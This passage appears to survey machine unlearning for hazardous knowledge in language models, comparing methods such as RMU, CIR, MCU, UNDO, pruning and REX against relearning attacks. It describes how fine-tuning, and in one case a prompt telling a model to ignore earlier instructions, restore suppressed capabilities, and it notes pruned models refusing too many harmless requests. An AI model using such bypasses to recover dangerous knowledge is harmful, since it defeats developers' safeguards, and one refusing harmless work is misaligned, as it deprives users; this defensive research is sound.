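*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applied PMC to coding models, which sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under an invented name. The researchers trained two models on 20 prompts that often led to invented names, then tested them on 40 reworded prompts. Their own method, Adaptive Unlearning, reinforces the real package names that a model generates and uses NPO against the invented ones.

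| Method | Invented packages, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Invented packages, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| PMC | 11.8% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

PMC did worse than plain gradient ascent on both measures for both models, the reverse of its ranking on TOFU. PMC is poorly suited to this task because it is designed for a known list of questions, and a model can generate fake package names in response to countless prompts. The comparison also comes from a paper proposing a rival method. Still, it shows that PMC's small effect on general skills in TOFU may not carry over to other tasks.

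Spracklen and colleagues also found that generating new samples too often could make Adaptive Unlearning less effective. When the method trained only once on each batch before replacing it, the rate of invented packages stayed at 13.8%. With 14 passes over each batch, the rate fell to 4.0%.

### Limits for dangerous knowledge

Scholten and colleagues designed PMC for privacy, and they define their goal as removing information from a model's outputs. Theorem 1 covers only the probabilities of answers, not what remains in the weights or internal representations. They report no relearning test in the main paper or its appendices, and they leave resistance to relearning for future work. The main text of *LLM Ghostbusters* doesn't report a relearning test either.

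The one-way loss in model collapse gives little reason to expect such resistance. A lost category can't return if the model learns only from its own output and the remaining kept data, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can add data that contains the lost answers. A language model also never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so even PMC's most complete collapse leaves some probability for further training to increase.

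The TOFU tests show that forgetting extends to paraphrases of the same questions, but removing a field such as hazardous virology would also require forgetting the answers to questions nobody listed. Random-label training did badly at this on science questions, and PMC has not been tested in a comparable way. A pilot on news articles went beyond question answering, but Scholten and colleagues drew no conclusions from it because they considered the benchmark inadequate.

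The reward would also need to change. It relies on ROUGE-L, which compares words, so a correct answer in different words can still earn a high reward. This matters less for an invented author's name or birthplace than for a technical procedure, which a model could describe in many ways. A developer would need a reward that detects the dangerous content, so someone would again have to specify what the model should lose.

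## Disrupting the internal representations of dangerous topics

Gradient ascent and Partial Model Collapse change a model through its answers. Other methods target the internal states from which the model produces those answers. They disrupt the patterns of activity that dangerous text causes and try to leave all other patterns alone, which is difficult because the patterns for different topics overlap.

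### How damage spreads between concepts

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a long list of numbers, its hidden state or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model in most of the experiments below, the list has 4,096 numbers. Concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. Models appear to store more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of two concepts, each of length one. If training moves a hidden state by a distance $\delta$ along $u$, the state's component along $v$ changes by

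$$\delta\,(u \cdot v)$$

This is zero only if the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, an edit to one concept interferes with the other.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated the weight update that would make a small Llama model less likely to finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They compared it with the updates for other statements using cosine similarity, which is 100% for updates in the same direction and 0% for perpendicular ones. The update for Madrid as the capital of Spain was 84% similar, while the update for the original fact was only 54% similar when written in German and 16% in Russian. Unlearning the English sentence could therefore damage the model's knowledge of Spain's capital more than its knowledge of the same fact about France in another language.

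Unlearning can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in several ways. The model could lose the link between France and Paris, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital" or the habit of following "is" with an answer. Most of the model's activity on this sentence is general rather than specific to the fact, so most of an ordinary unlearning update changes general knowledge and skills.

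### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

The best-known method of this kind is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU picks a random direction $u$ of length one before training starts and pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards it. It also holds the hidden states for other text where they were:

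$$L = \underset{x \in D_f}{\mathbb{E}} \sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha \underset{x \in D_r}{\mathbb{E}} \sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2$$

$D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, $h(t)$ is the model's hidden state for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's hidden state for that token at the same layer. $c$ sets how far to push the hidden states on hazardous text, and $\alpha$ balances the forget and retain terms. Both terms are squared distances, so RMU's loss can't fall below zero, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. At the minimum of the forget term, every token of hazardous text produces the same meaningless state, so the later layers receive no useful information.

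The preprint of the WMDP paper described a predecessor, CUT, with a less random target. CUT moved each hidden state in a direction calculated by subtracting the state for "You are an expert at" a topic from the state for "You are a novice at" it. These were its scores in 2024, when guessing would give 25% on WMDP:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
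| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

This was far better than the older methods in the same comparison. Linear probes on the unlearned models did only slightly better than guessing, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. But the damage spread to nearby subjects. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply with CUT, and Li and colleagues report the same problem with RMU. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave the model no information about which biology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology text for this purpose, but CUT worked better without it because training on similar text tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

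RMU gives every hazardous token the same target. This is an extreme form of the shared drift that hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments, and it seems to have a similar result. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes much of the effect to large amounts of "junk" in the hidden states. Removing the junk restored a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it.

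RMU also does poorly on some newer models. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for general knowledge, so a method has to do well on both. RMU raised the combined score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but only from 0.27 to 0.28 on Olmo 3, and it didn't change the score on Llama 3.1 (0.29) or Qwen 2.5 (0.30). The best value of $\alpha$ varied a lot between models, so better tuning might have helped.

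Two other tests on Llama 3.1 suggest that tuning wouldn't help much. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran RMU until the model was close to guessing on WMDP's biology questions, and its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) stopped every method as soon as it had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text. By then, RMU had lowered the average probability of correct answers in biology only from 0.160 to 0.159. Researchers still use RMU as a standard of comparison. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two older models.

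### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to remove the general part of an update before applying it. It works on the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time and seem to store most factual knowledge. For one weight matrix $W$ in such a module, an ordinary training step is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top$$

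where $a_t$ is the activation that enters the module at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the module's output. CIR cleans both vectors first:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations and gradients at each module.
2. Calculate the average activation and subtract it from all of them, which centres them on zero.
3. Find the principal components of the centred activations. These are perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them.
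4. Take each new activation and remove its part along the average, then its parts along the top 24 components.
5. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 components.
6. Update the weights using only what is left, and recompute the components after each pass through the data.

With $m$ for the direction of the average and $v_i$ for the components, step 4 is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24} (a' \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

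CIR treats a direction as irrelevant if it is common across the forget set, because it probably isn't specific to any one fact.

A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the first number in an activation is high for any sentence about capital cities, and the second is high only for France. The activation is (2, 1) for the France sentence and (2, 0) for the Spain sentence. An update built from one activation affects another in proportion to their dot product. An ordinary update from the France sentence therefore has an effect of 5 on France and 4 on Spain, so Spain suffers 80% as much. Now remove the common direction (1, 0):

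$$(2, 1) - 2\,(1, 0) = (0, 1)$$

The cleaned update has an effect of 1 on France and 0 on Spain. It is only a fifth as strong on its target, so the developer needs larger steps or more of them. The separation is less precise in a real model, because common directions can encode some of the unwanted knowledge and rare ones can encode something useful.

CIR also needs a loss to produce the gradients. Sondej and Yang first tried lowering the score of the correct answer directly. This stopped the model from producing the answer, but the model could still recognise it in a multiple-choice question. They then designed an "MLP breaking" loss, which tries to make each module's output $o$ perpendicular to its original output $o_0$:

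$$L_{\text{break}} = \frac{\max(0,\; o \cdot o_0)}{\text{average of } \|o_0\|^2}$$

A second loss keeps hidden states on the retain set close to the original ones.

### How well CIR survives relearning

Sondej and Yang selected 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and, for each question, wrote three short sentences stating the fact it tests. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, retrained the model on 80% of them, and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. This design comes from Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. As in Zheng and colleagues' test with biographies, a rise in accuracy suggests that the model still held some of the facts.

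Training with CIR stopped as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%, while older methods were allowed to raise it by 3%. After relearning, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. These ratios are so large because the older methods barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy in biology started at about 64%, so a ratio of 80 means that the best older method had lowered it by less than one percentage point.

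Xiao and colleagues retested CIR on the same model and questions, measuring accuracy as the average probability the model gave to the right option. In biology, CIR with the MLP breaking loss lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 22.1%, and relearning raised it to 29.7%. In cybersecurity, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 20.2%, then rose to 37.2%. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points from 65.1%, so CIR caused very little general damage. Biology accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing even after relearning, but a substantial part of the cybersecurity knowledge came back.

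Some of that rise may not be recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which relearning had raised accuracy, but in only 14% of the other seven. Retraining may have taught the model to guess well, for instance by picking the longest option. The recovery also looks larger because accuracy started below 25%, a score that a model with no knowledge can reach by guessing at random.

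Sondej and Yang also compared 50 unlearning runs with different settings and marked where in each run the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Relearning usually reversed the forgetting achieved after that point, but it did not raise accuracy above its level there. They think this happens because general damage also shows up in the attacker's training data, so retraining repairs it and the facts that depended on it return. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which the pattern held, so the exact figure may not apply to other models. When they let CIR do up to 1% damage, the result after relearning was only slightly better, which surprised them but fits the pattern.

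### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues tested this explanation by tracking hidden states through unlearning and relearning. They split the states into principal components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation between tokens, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. For each component $v_k$ they calculated

$$R_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

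where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the original, unlearned and relearned states. A value of 1 means that relearning fully reversed the change along that component, and 0 means that it reversed none.

Gradient ascent on the cybersecurity facts caused changes mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed a much smaller share of the changes along the minor components. NPO, RMU and MLP breaking gave the same pattern.

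A simplified model in which small weight changes have linear effects suggests why. If the hidden states have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, then after $T$ steps of relearning

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-\kappa \sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 3% along the minor one. But with 100 times as many steps, it would reverse 95% there too. The formula therefore predicts a delay, and a patient attacker could wait it out. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components mostly hold details of individual examples, so training on related text pushes them in inconsistent directions and may never restore them. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who has text containing the missing facts themselves.

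Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the dominant components from the hidden states before calculating the loss. With $P(h)$ for what remains of a state $h$, the MLP breaking loss for each token becomes

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{P(o)\cdot P(o_0)}{\|P(o_0)\|^2}\right)$$

Suppose a module's original output is (2, 1), where the first number is again the part along the common direction. The unmodified loss reaches zero if the output changes to (−0.5, 1), because the dot product is then −1 + 1, even though the second number, the part specific to France, hasn't changed. MCU leaves out the first number, so its loss reaches zero only when the second number does.

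CIR and MCU can work together because CIR filters the weight update and MCU changes the loss that produces it. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning. "Years" is a set of questions about the dates of 20th-century events. The last column shows the range of MMLU scores across the three unlearning tasks.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
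| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% | 58.7–61.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% | 60.3–61.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

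CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU to MLP breaking alone lowers accuracy after relearning by only one to four points. Adding it to CIR lowers accuracy by a further three to nine points, bringing biology accuracy close to chance. When Xiao and colleagues compared versions that had forgotten equally well before relearning, MCU still lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology. It also helped on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

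Sharpness-aware minimisation, a rival to MCU, looks for weights around which the loss is flat, so that small changes to the weights matter less. When Xiao and colleagues combined it with CIR and MLP breaking, it did better than MCU in cybersecurity, with a lower accuracy after relearning (28.5%), but worse on the other two datasets.

### Are shared directions the cause?

Both papers attribute shallow forgetting to edits to directions that many topics share. The best evidence is a comparison in which Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of directions from the loss each time and varied only which ones. In cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9% when they removed directions from further down the list, and 37.6% when they removed random ones. The order was the same in biology, with smaller differences. When they left out the projection's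 separate step for the average, however, accuracy after relearning in biology rose to 35.4%, which was worse than without MCU.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues measured what share of each weight update, within the components they analysed, fell in the top 50 for the biology forget set. The share was 33–41% for four older unlearning methods and 34% for brief retraining on the forget set, so the older methods and the retraining were changing many of the same directions. The top components corresponded to general words such as "virus" and "the", while the lower ones responded to specialised details.

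Their own method, a successor to CIR, put only about 6% of its update there. It weakens the top components instead of deleting them and applies one combined update at the end. On Llama 3.1, the average probability of correct biology answers fell from 0.160 to 0.017 and rose only to 0.033 after relearning. Results were weaker for harmful tendencies, which Sondej and Yang had expected to be harder to remove because the representations behind them are common in ordinary text. For answers that encourage cruelty to animals, the probability per token after relearning was 13% lower than without unlearning. Over 50 tokens, this reduces the probability of one exact answer to about 0.1% of its original value, but the model could still give a different cruel answer.

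The simplest version of the explanation doesn't account for why CIR made forgetting much more durable. Even with CIR, the changes in hidden states were concentrated in the dominant components, and relearning still reversed those changes most. Xiao and colleagues suggest that CIR's durability depends on the curvature of the relearning loss in weight space. As in Rosati and colleagues' approximation, relearning would leave changes in place in directions where its loss is nearly flat, and CIR probably makes its changes in those directions. This is plausible, but it relies on a simplified model, and Xiao and colleagues didn't measure the curvature.

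The tests also cover an easier problem than RMU's original one, which was to remove knowledge of a whole field using a limited sample of text. CIR, MCU and the method in *RepSelect* all trained on sentences that stated every fact in the test, so the results don't show whether the models also forget dangerous facts missing from the training text. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material.

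Another missing test is to retrain these models on the forgotten facts themselves and compare how quickly they and a filtered model learn them. Retraining on other facts can reveal hidden knowledge, but someone who wants a dangerous capability back would use the most relevant text available. The results also need independent replication. Xiao and colleagues are a separate team from CIR's designers, but they reused the same questions and the same kind of relearning test. The results for MCU come from its own designers, and *RepSelect* includes neither CIR nor MCU in its comparison.

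## Damaging the whole network and rebuilding the wanted part

CIR and similar methods change a small part of a finished network, so any knowledge they miss stays in the weights. A more drastic option is to throw away some or all of the trained weights and teach the network the wanted skills again, for example by distillation.

In distillation, a student model learns to copy the outputs of a teacher model. A language model's output at each point in a text is a probability for every possible next token. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the student gives it $p(v)$, training minimises

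$$D = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

which is zero only when the two models agree on every token. Developers mostly use distillation to make small models that are cheap to run, and the student usually loses some of the teacher's abilities. For unlearning, this loss can work as a filter. If a skill has no effect on the teacher's outputs, the student has nothing to copy.

### Why matching the outputs isn't enough

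Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether it matters which weights the student starts from. They used two small settings in which they controlled all the training data:

- **Language.** A model with 100 million parameters learned from equal amounts of English and Korean text. Korean was the unwanted skill, so the filtered model saw only English.
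- **Arithmetic.** A model with 300 million parameters learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English. The filtered model saw no multiplication or division.

In each setting, two students were trained to match the filtered model's outputs on text that included the unwanted material. One student started from the model that had both skills, and the other started from random weights. After training, both gave almost exactly the same probabilities as the filtered model.

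The researchers then retrained all three models on the unwanted skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best score reached with any rate at each point. The student that started from trained weights recovered the skill quickly. The fresh student and the filtered model learned it slowly, at about the same rate.

When an ordinary unlearning method fails a relearning test, a better method might still have worked. Here the student matched an ideal target almost perfectly, yet the skill was still in its weights. This is a problem for any benchmark that compares only outputs. For example, a model could be nearly indistinguishable from a filtered model on TOFU's forget quality measure and still relearn the skill much faster than the filtered model would.

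### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who already had a filtered model could use it directly, so the method needs a different teacher. Lee and colleagues made one by applying an ordinary unlearning method to the original model. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, which is about the loss a model would have if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%.

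The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a network with random weights, using as many training steps as the original pretraining. The distilled networks generally relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as slow as the filtered model.

### UNDO: partial damage, then repair

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that keeps part of the old one. They call it UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It has three steps:

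1. **Suppress.** Apply an ordinary unlearning method to get a model that no longer shows the skill.
2. **Damage.** Make a copy of this model and change all its weights at once.
3. **Repair.** Distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy reaches 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The formula for the damage is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

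Here $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much damage to do, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The network is unchanged when $\alpha = 0$ and entirely new when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 before the noise is added. The main tests used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the noise at that setting only 6% as large as a new network's starting weights.

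Most of the damage thus consists of shrinking the network's weights, which removes nothing by itself, as in Stone and Jupp's linear network. The unwanted skill must therefore disappear mainly during the repair. This is probably because the shrunken network works badly and has to change a lot to recover, and training on the teacher's outputs restores only the wanted skills.

Lee and colleagues tested 11 values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They measured robustness by comparing scores on the unwanted skill after relearning:

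$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose relearning brings the merely unlearned model to 80% accuracy and the filtered model to 50%. If the UNDO model reaches 65%, its robustness is 0.5.

A higher $\alpha$ made the model more robust but lengthened the repair. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. The noise scale $\beta$ had much less effect.

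At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of the filtered model using 60–80% of the compute needed to train that model. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the first step uses a forget set. At $\alpha = 0.6$, UNDO was more robust than methods designed to resist relearning, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which deteriorated under the longest retraining.

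### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP, using Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters. The repair step was now the obstacle. The table shows the model's MMLU score after different amounts of damage and the repair that followed:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
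| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. In the small settings, repairing a model at $\alpha = 0.6$ had taken 20–35% of the pretraining data. For Gemma, the researchers' budget covered only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount it was originally trained on.

They therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$ with no noise. UNDO still slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, whether the unlearning method was MaxEnt or RMU, even against the most effective of several kinds of retraining. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair. The table supports this explanation, but UNDO has still been shown to come close to the robustness of a model trained on filtered data only for Korean and arithmetic in very small models.

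### Teachers that reveal too much

Distillation can remove a capability from the student only to the extent that the teacher's outputs no longer show it. RMU worked badly in the arithmetic experiments. At its mildest setting, the model still got 23% of multiplication and division problems right, and getting this below 5% cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 52%. The student distilled from the RMU model quickly relearned multiplication and division.

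In another test, Lee and colleagues made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees. Its student was also vulnerable to relearning. They say filtering the training data would have prevented this vulnerability.

Such leaks are possible because a teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text does. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns, one of them secret, and the teacher's training data included both. A harmless sentence names only the public town, but the teacher also gives the secret one a high probability at that point, so the student learns both. Removing sensitive sentences from the distillation data wouldn't stop this. In a preliminary test with a teacher that had not unlearned anything, filtering the distillation data failed in the story setting but worked better for Korean.

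Fabien Roger, whose relearning test Sondej and Yang used for CIR, questioned whether unlearning before distillation adds much beyond filtering the data. He suspects that an RMU model behaves normally unless a text looks harmful, and then produces noise. Distilling it would be much like using a classifier to remove harmful text, and a purpose-built classifier might be cheaper. The researchers replied that small differences in the teacher's outputs on harmless text probably matter, but they had not tested this. They also noted that a developer can check and improve an unlearned teacher before distilling it, while the effects of filtering appear only after a full training run.

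Distillation can also make very shallow suppression harder to bypass with prompts. *DUET* (2026) starts with a teacher that avoids a topic only because of text added to its prompt. On questions about Harry Potter, the added text lowered the teacher's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised the score to 37.6. The same prompt raised the distilled student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This tests only prompting, so it doesn't show how the student would respond to retraining.

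### A test with a filtered teacher and a larger student

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher. Their student was Zephyr-7B, which already had the hazardous knowledge. The student wrote its own text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, while a second loss preserved its general skills. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems to see whether the biology came back:

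| Model | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr-7B after distillation | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

RMU removed more at first but lost much of its effect, while the distilled model barely changed. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, a student that started from trained weights relearned quickly, but they retrained it on the unwanted skill itself. The mathematics problems used here contain no biology to relearn, so the two results need not conflict.

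A related experiment by Shang and colleagues suggests that the protection would fail against someone who used relevant data. They distilled a model pretrained to be safe into an ordinary one, then fine-tuned this student on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. With up to 10% harmful examples, the student stayed safer than a model that had received only ordinary safety training. From 20%, it was no safer, although the model pretrained to be safe was still much harder to corrupt. The student had copied that model's safe behaviour without most of its resistance to harmful training, as one would expect from Lee and colleagues' experiment.

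### Pruning unwanted skills

Pruning damages a network by deleting weights or whole neurons. Engineers normally use it to make models smaller while trying to preserve everything they can do. An early attempt to use it for unlearning, *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), removed neurons that mattered more for an unwanted skill than for overall performance. It found that some neurons are specialised enough that removing them harms the unwanted skill more than overall performance.

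Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that skills often overlap too much for simple pruning. Their toy networks had to decide whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string was odd or even. Each network learned two groups of such tasks. The researchers then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one group, scoring each neuron $g$ by how much its removal changed the average loss on the wanted task:

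$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{\text{without } g})\right]\right|$$

Even when the network was pruned as much as possible without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the other skill. How much came back depended heavily on the random seed.

A different approach removed the unwanted skill. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task and added a penalty to the loss:

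$$\lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The inner sum covers all the weights of one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted task needs them. It also shrinks weights that retain-only fine-tuning would leave alone. After this training, the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning, though the task was very simple and the recovery test was brief.

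Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. Pruning followed by some retraining needed less data than distilling a new network to reach the same performance. Surprisingly, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The researchers didn't measure which other skills survived. Pruning may need less data because it keeps more of the old network, which would be a disadvantage for removing dangerous knowledge.

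Removing a much smaller share of a model's weights can greatly change its behaviour without removing knowledge. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model give harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Deleting 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters, sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks.

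The pruned models mostly kept their general abilities, although they refused too many harmless requests. Fine-tuning them on harmful examples largely restored the harmful behaviour, so pruning had disrupted how the models produced harmful answers but hadn't erased the knowledge behind them. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same method on factual knowledge, they couldn't separate that knowledge from other abilities.

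Ordinary tests may also miss damage from pruning. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Sumanathilaka (2026) found that removing neurons can turn a working circuit into one that produces systematic errors. Sumanathilaka warns that such damage might appear only on unusual inputs or after further fine-tuning.

### Putting knowledge where it can be cut out

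Pruning would work better if dangerous knowledge sat in its own part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this during pretraining with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted can update only those parts, while text labelled as wanted runs through the network with them switched off. Text without a clear label trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

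The researchers used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on biology until its loss matched that of a normal model:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
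| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

SGTM was as robust as the stricter filter and gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, but it needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. It also tolerates labelling mistakes, because unlabelled biology text tends to update mostly the reserved parts. However, a developer has to choose what to isolate before training starts.

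*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to finished models. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts used most for hazardous text compared with general text. The developer trains only the new experts on hazardous material and trains the old ones on general text, so that the old experts' hazardous knowledge fades. The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to clean up the rest.

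Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. These are the biology scores on WMDP for REX and RMU:

| Model | Original | REX | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

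These models are far larger than those in the UNDO experiments, but the comparison gave REX an advantage. For the other methods, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model directly. For REX, they put the removable experts back, fine-tuned the complete model and then removed the experts again. Any biology knowledge that this training revived could therefore collect in the experts they were about to remove. This procedure is useful to a developer who wants to continue training before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, and the results don't show what happens when that person retrains it.

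The cuts also caused only part of the drop in the biology score. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered it from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU lowered it the rest of the way to 29.6%.

### The cost for a leading model

Rebuilding even part of a leading model would take a lot of compute. Roger pointed out that UNDO needed about 30% of the compute of training from scratch to get halfway to the robustness of a filtered model. He had expected much better results, but accepted that a run with a low $\alpha$, which takes less compute, could help a developer test a removal before committing to full distillation. The figures may overstate the compute needed. Full distillation took about as much compute as retraining in these experiments, but another commenter expected it to take closer to 10% as much, and AI companies may have more efficient methods.

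This method adds less cost for smaller models that a company already plans to distil from a larger one. The company would only need to make the teacher unlearn the dangerous material first and start the student from fresh weights. The company's largest model is harder to rebuild because there is no larger model to distil it from. Rebuilding it from its own outputs could cost a large share of what its original training cost.

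In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee concluded that it may be impossible to remove a capability robustly with little compute after ordinary training. In his view, a network's weights support many skills at once, so removing one requires rebuilding much of the structure they share. He thinks enough damage is necessary for robust removal but doesn't guarantee it.

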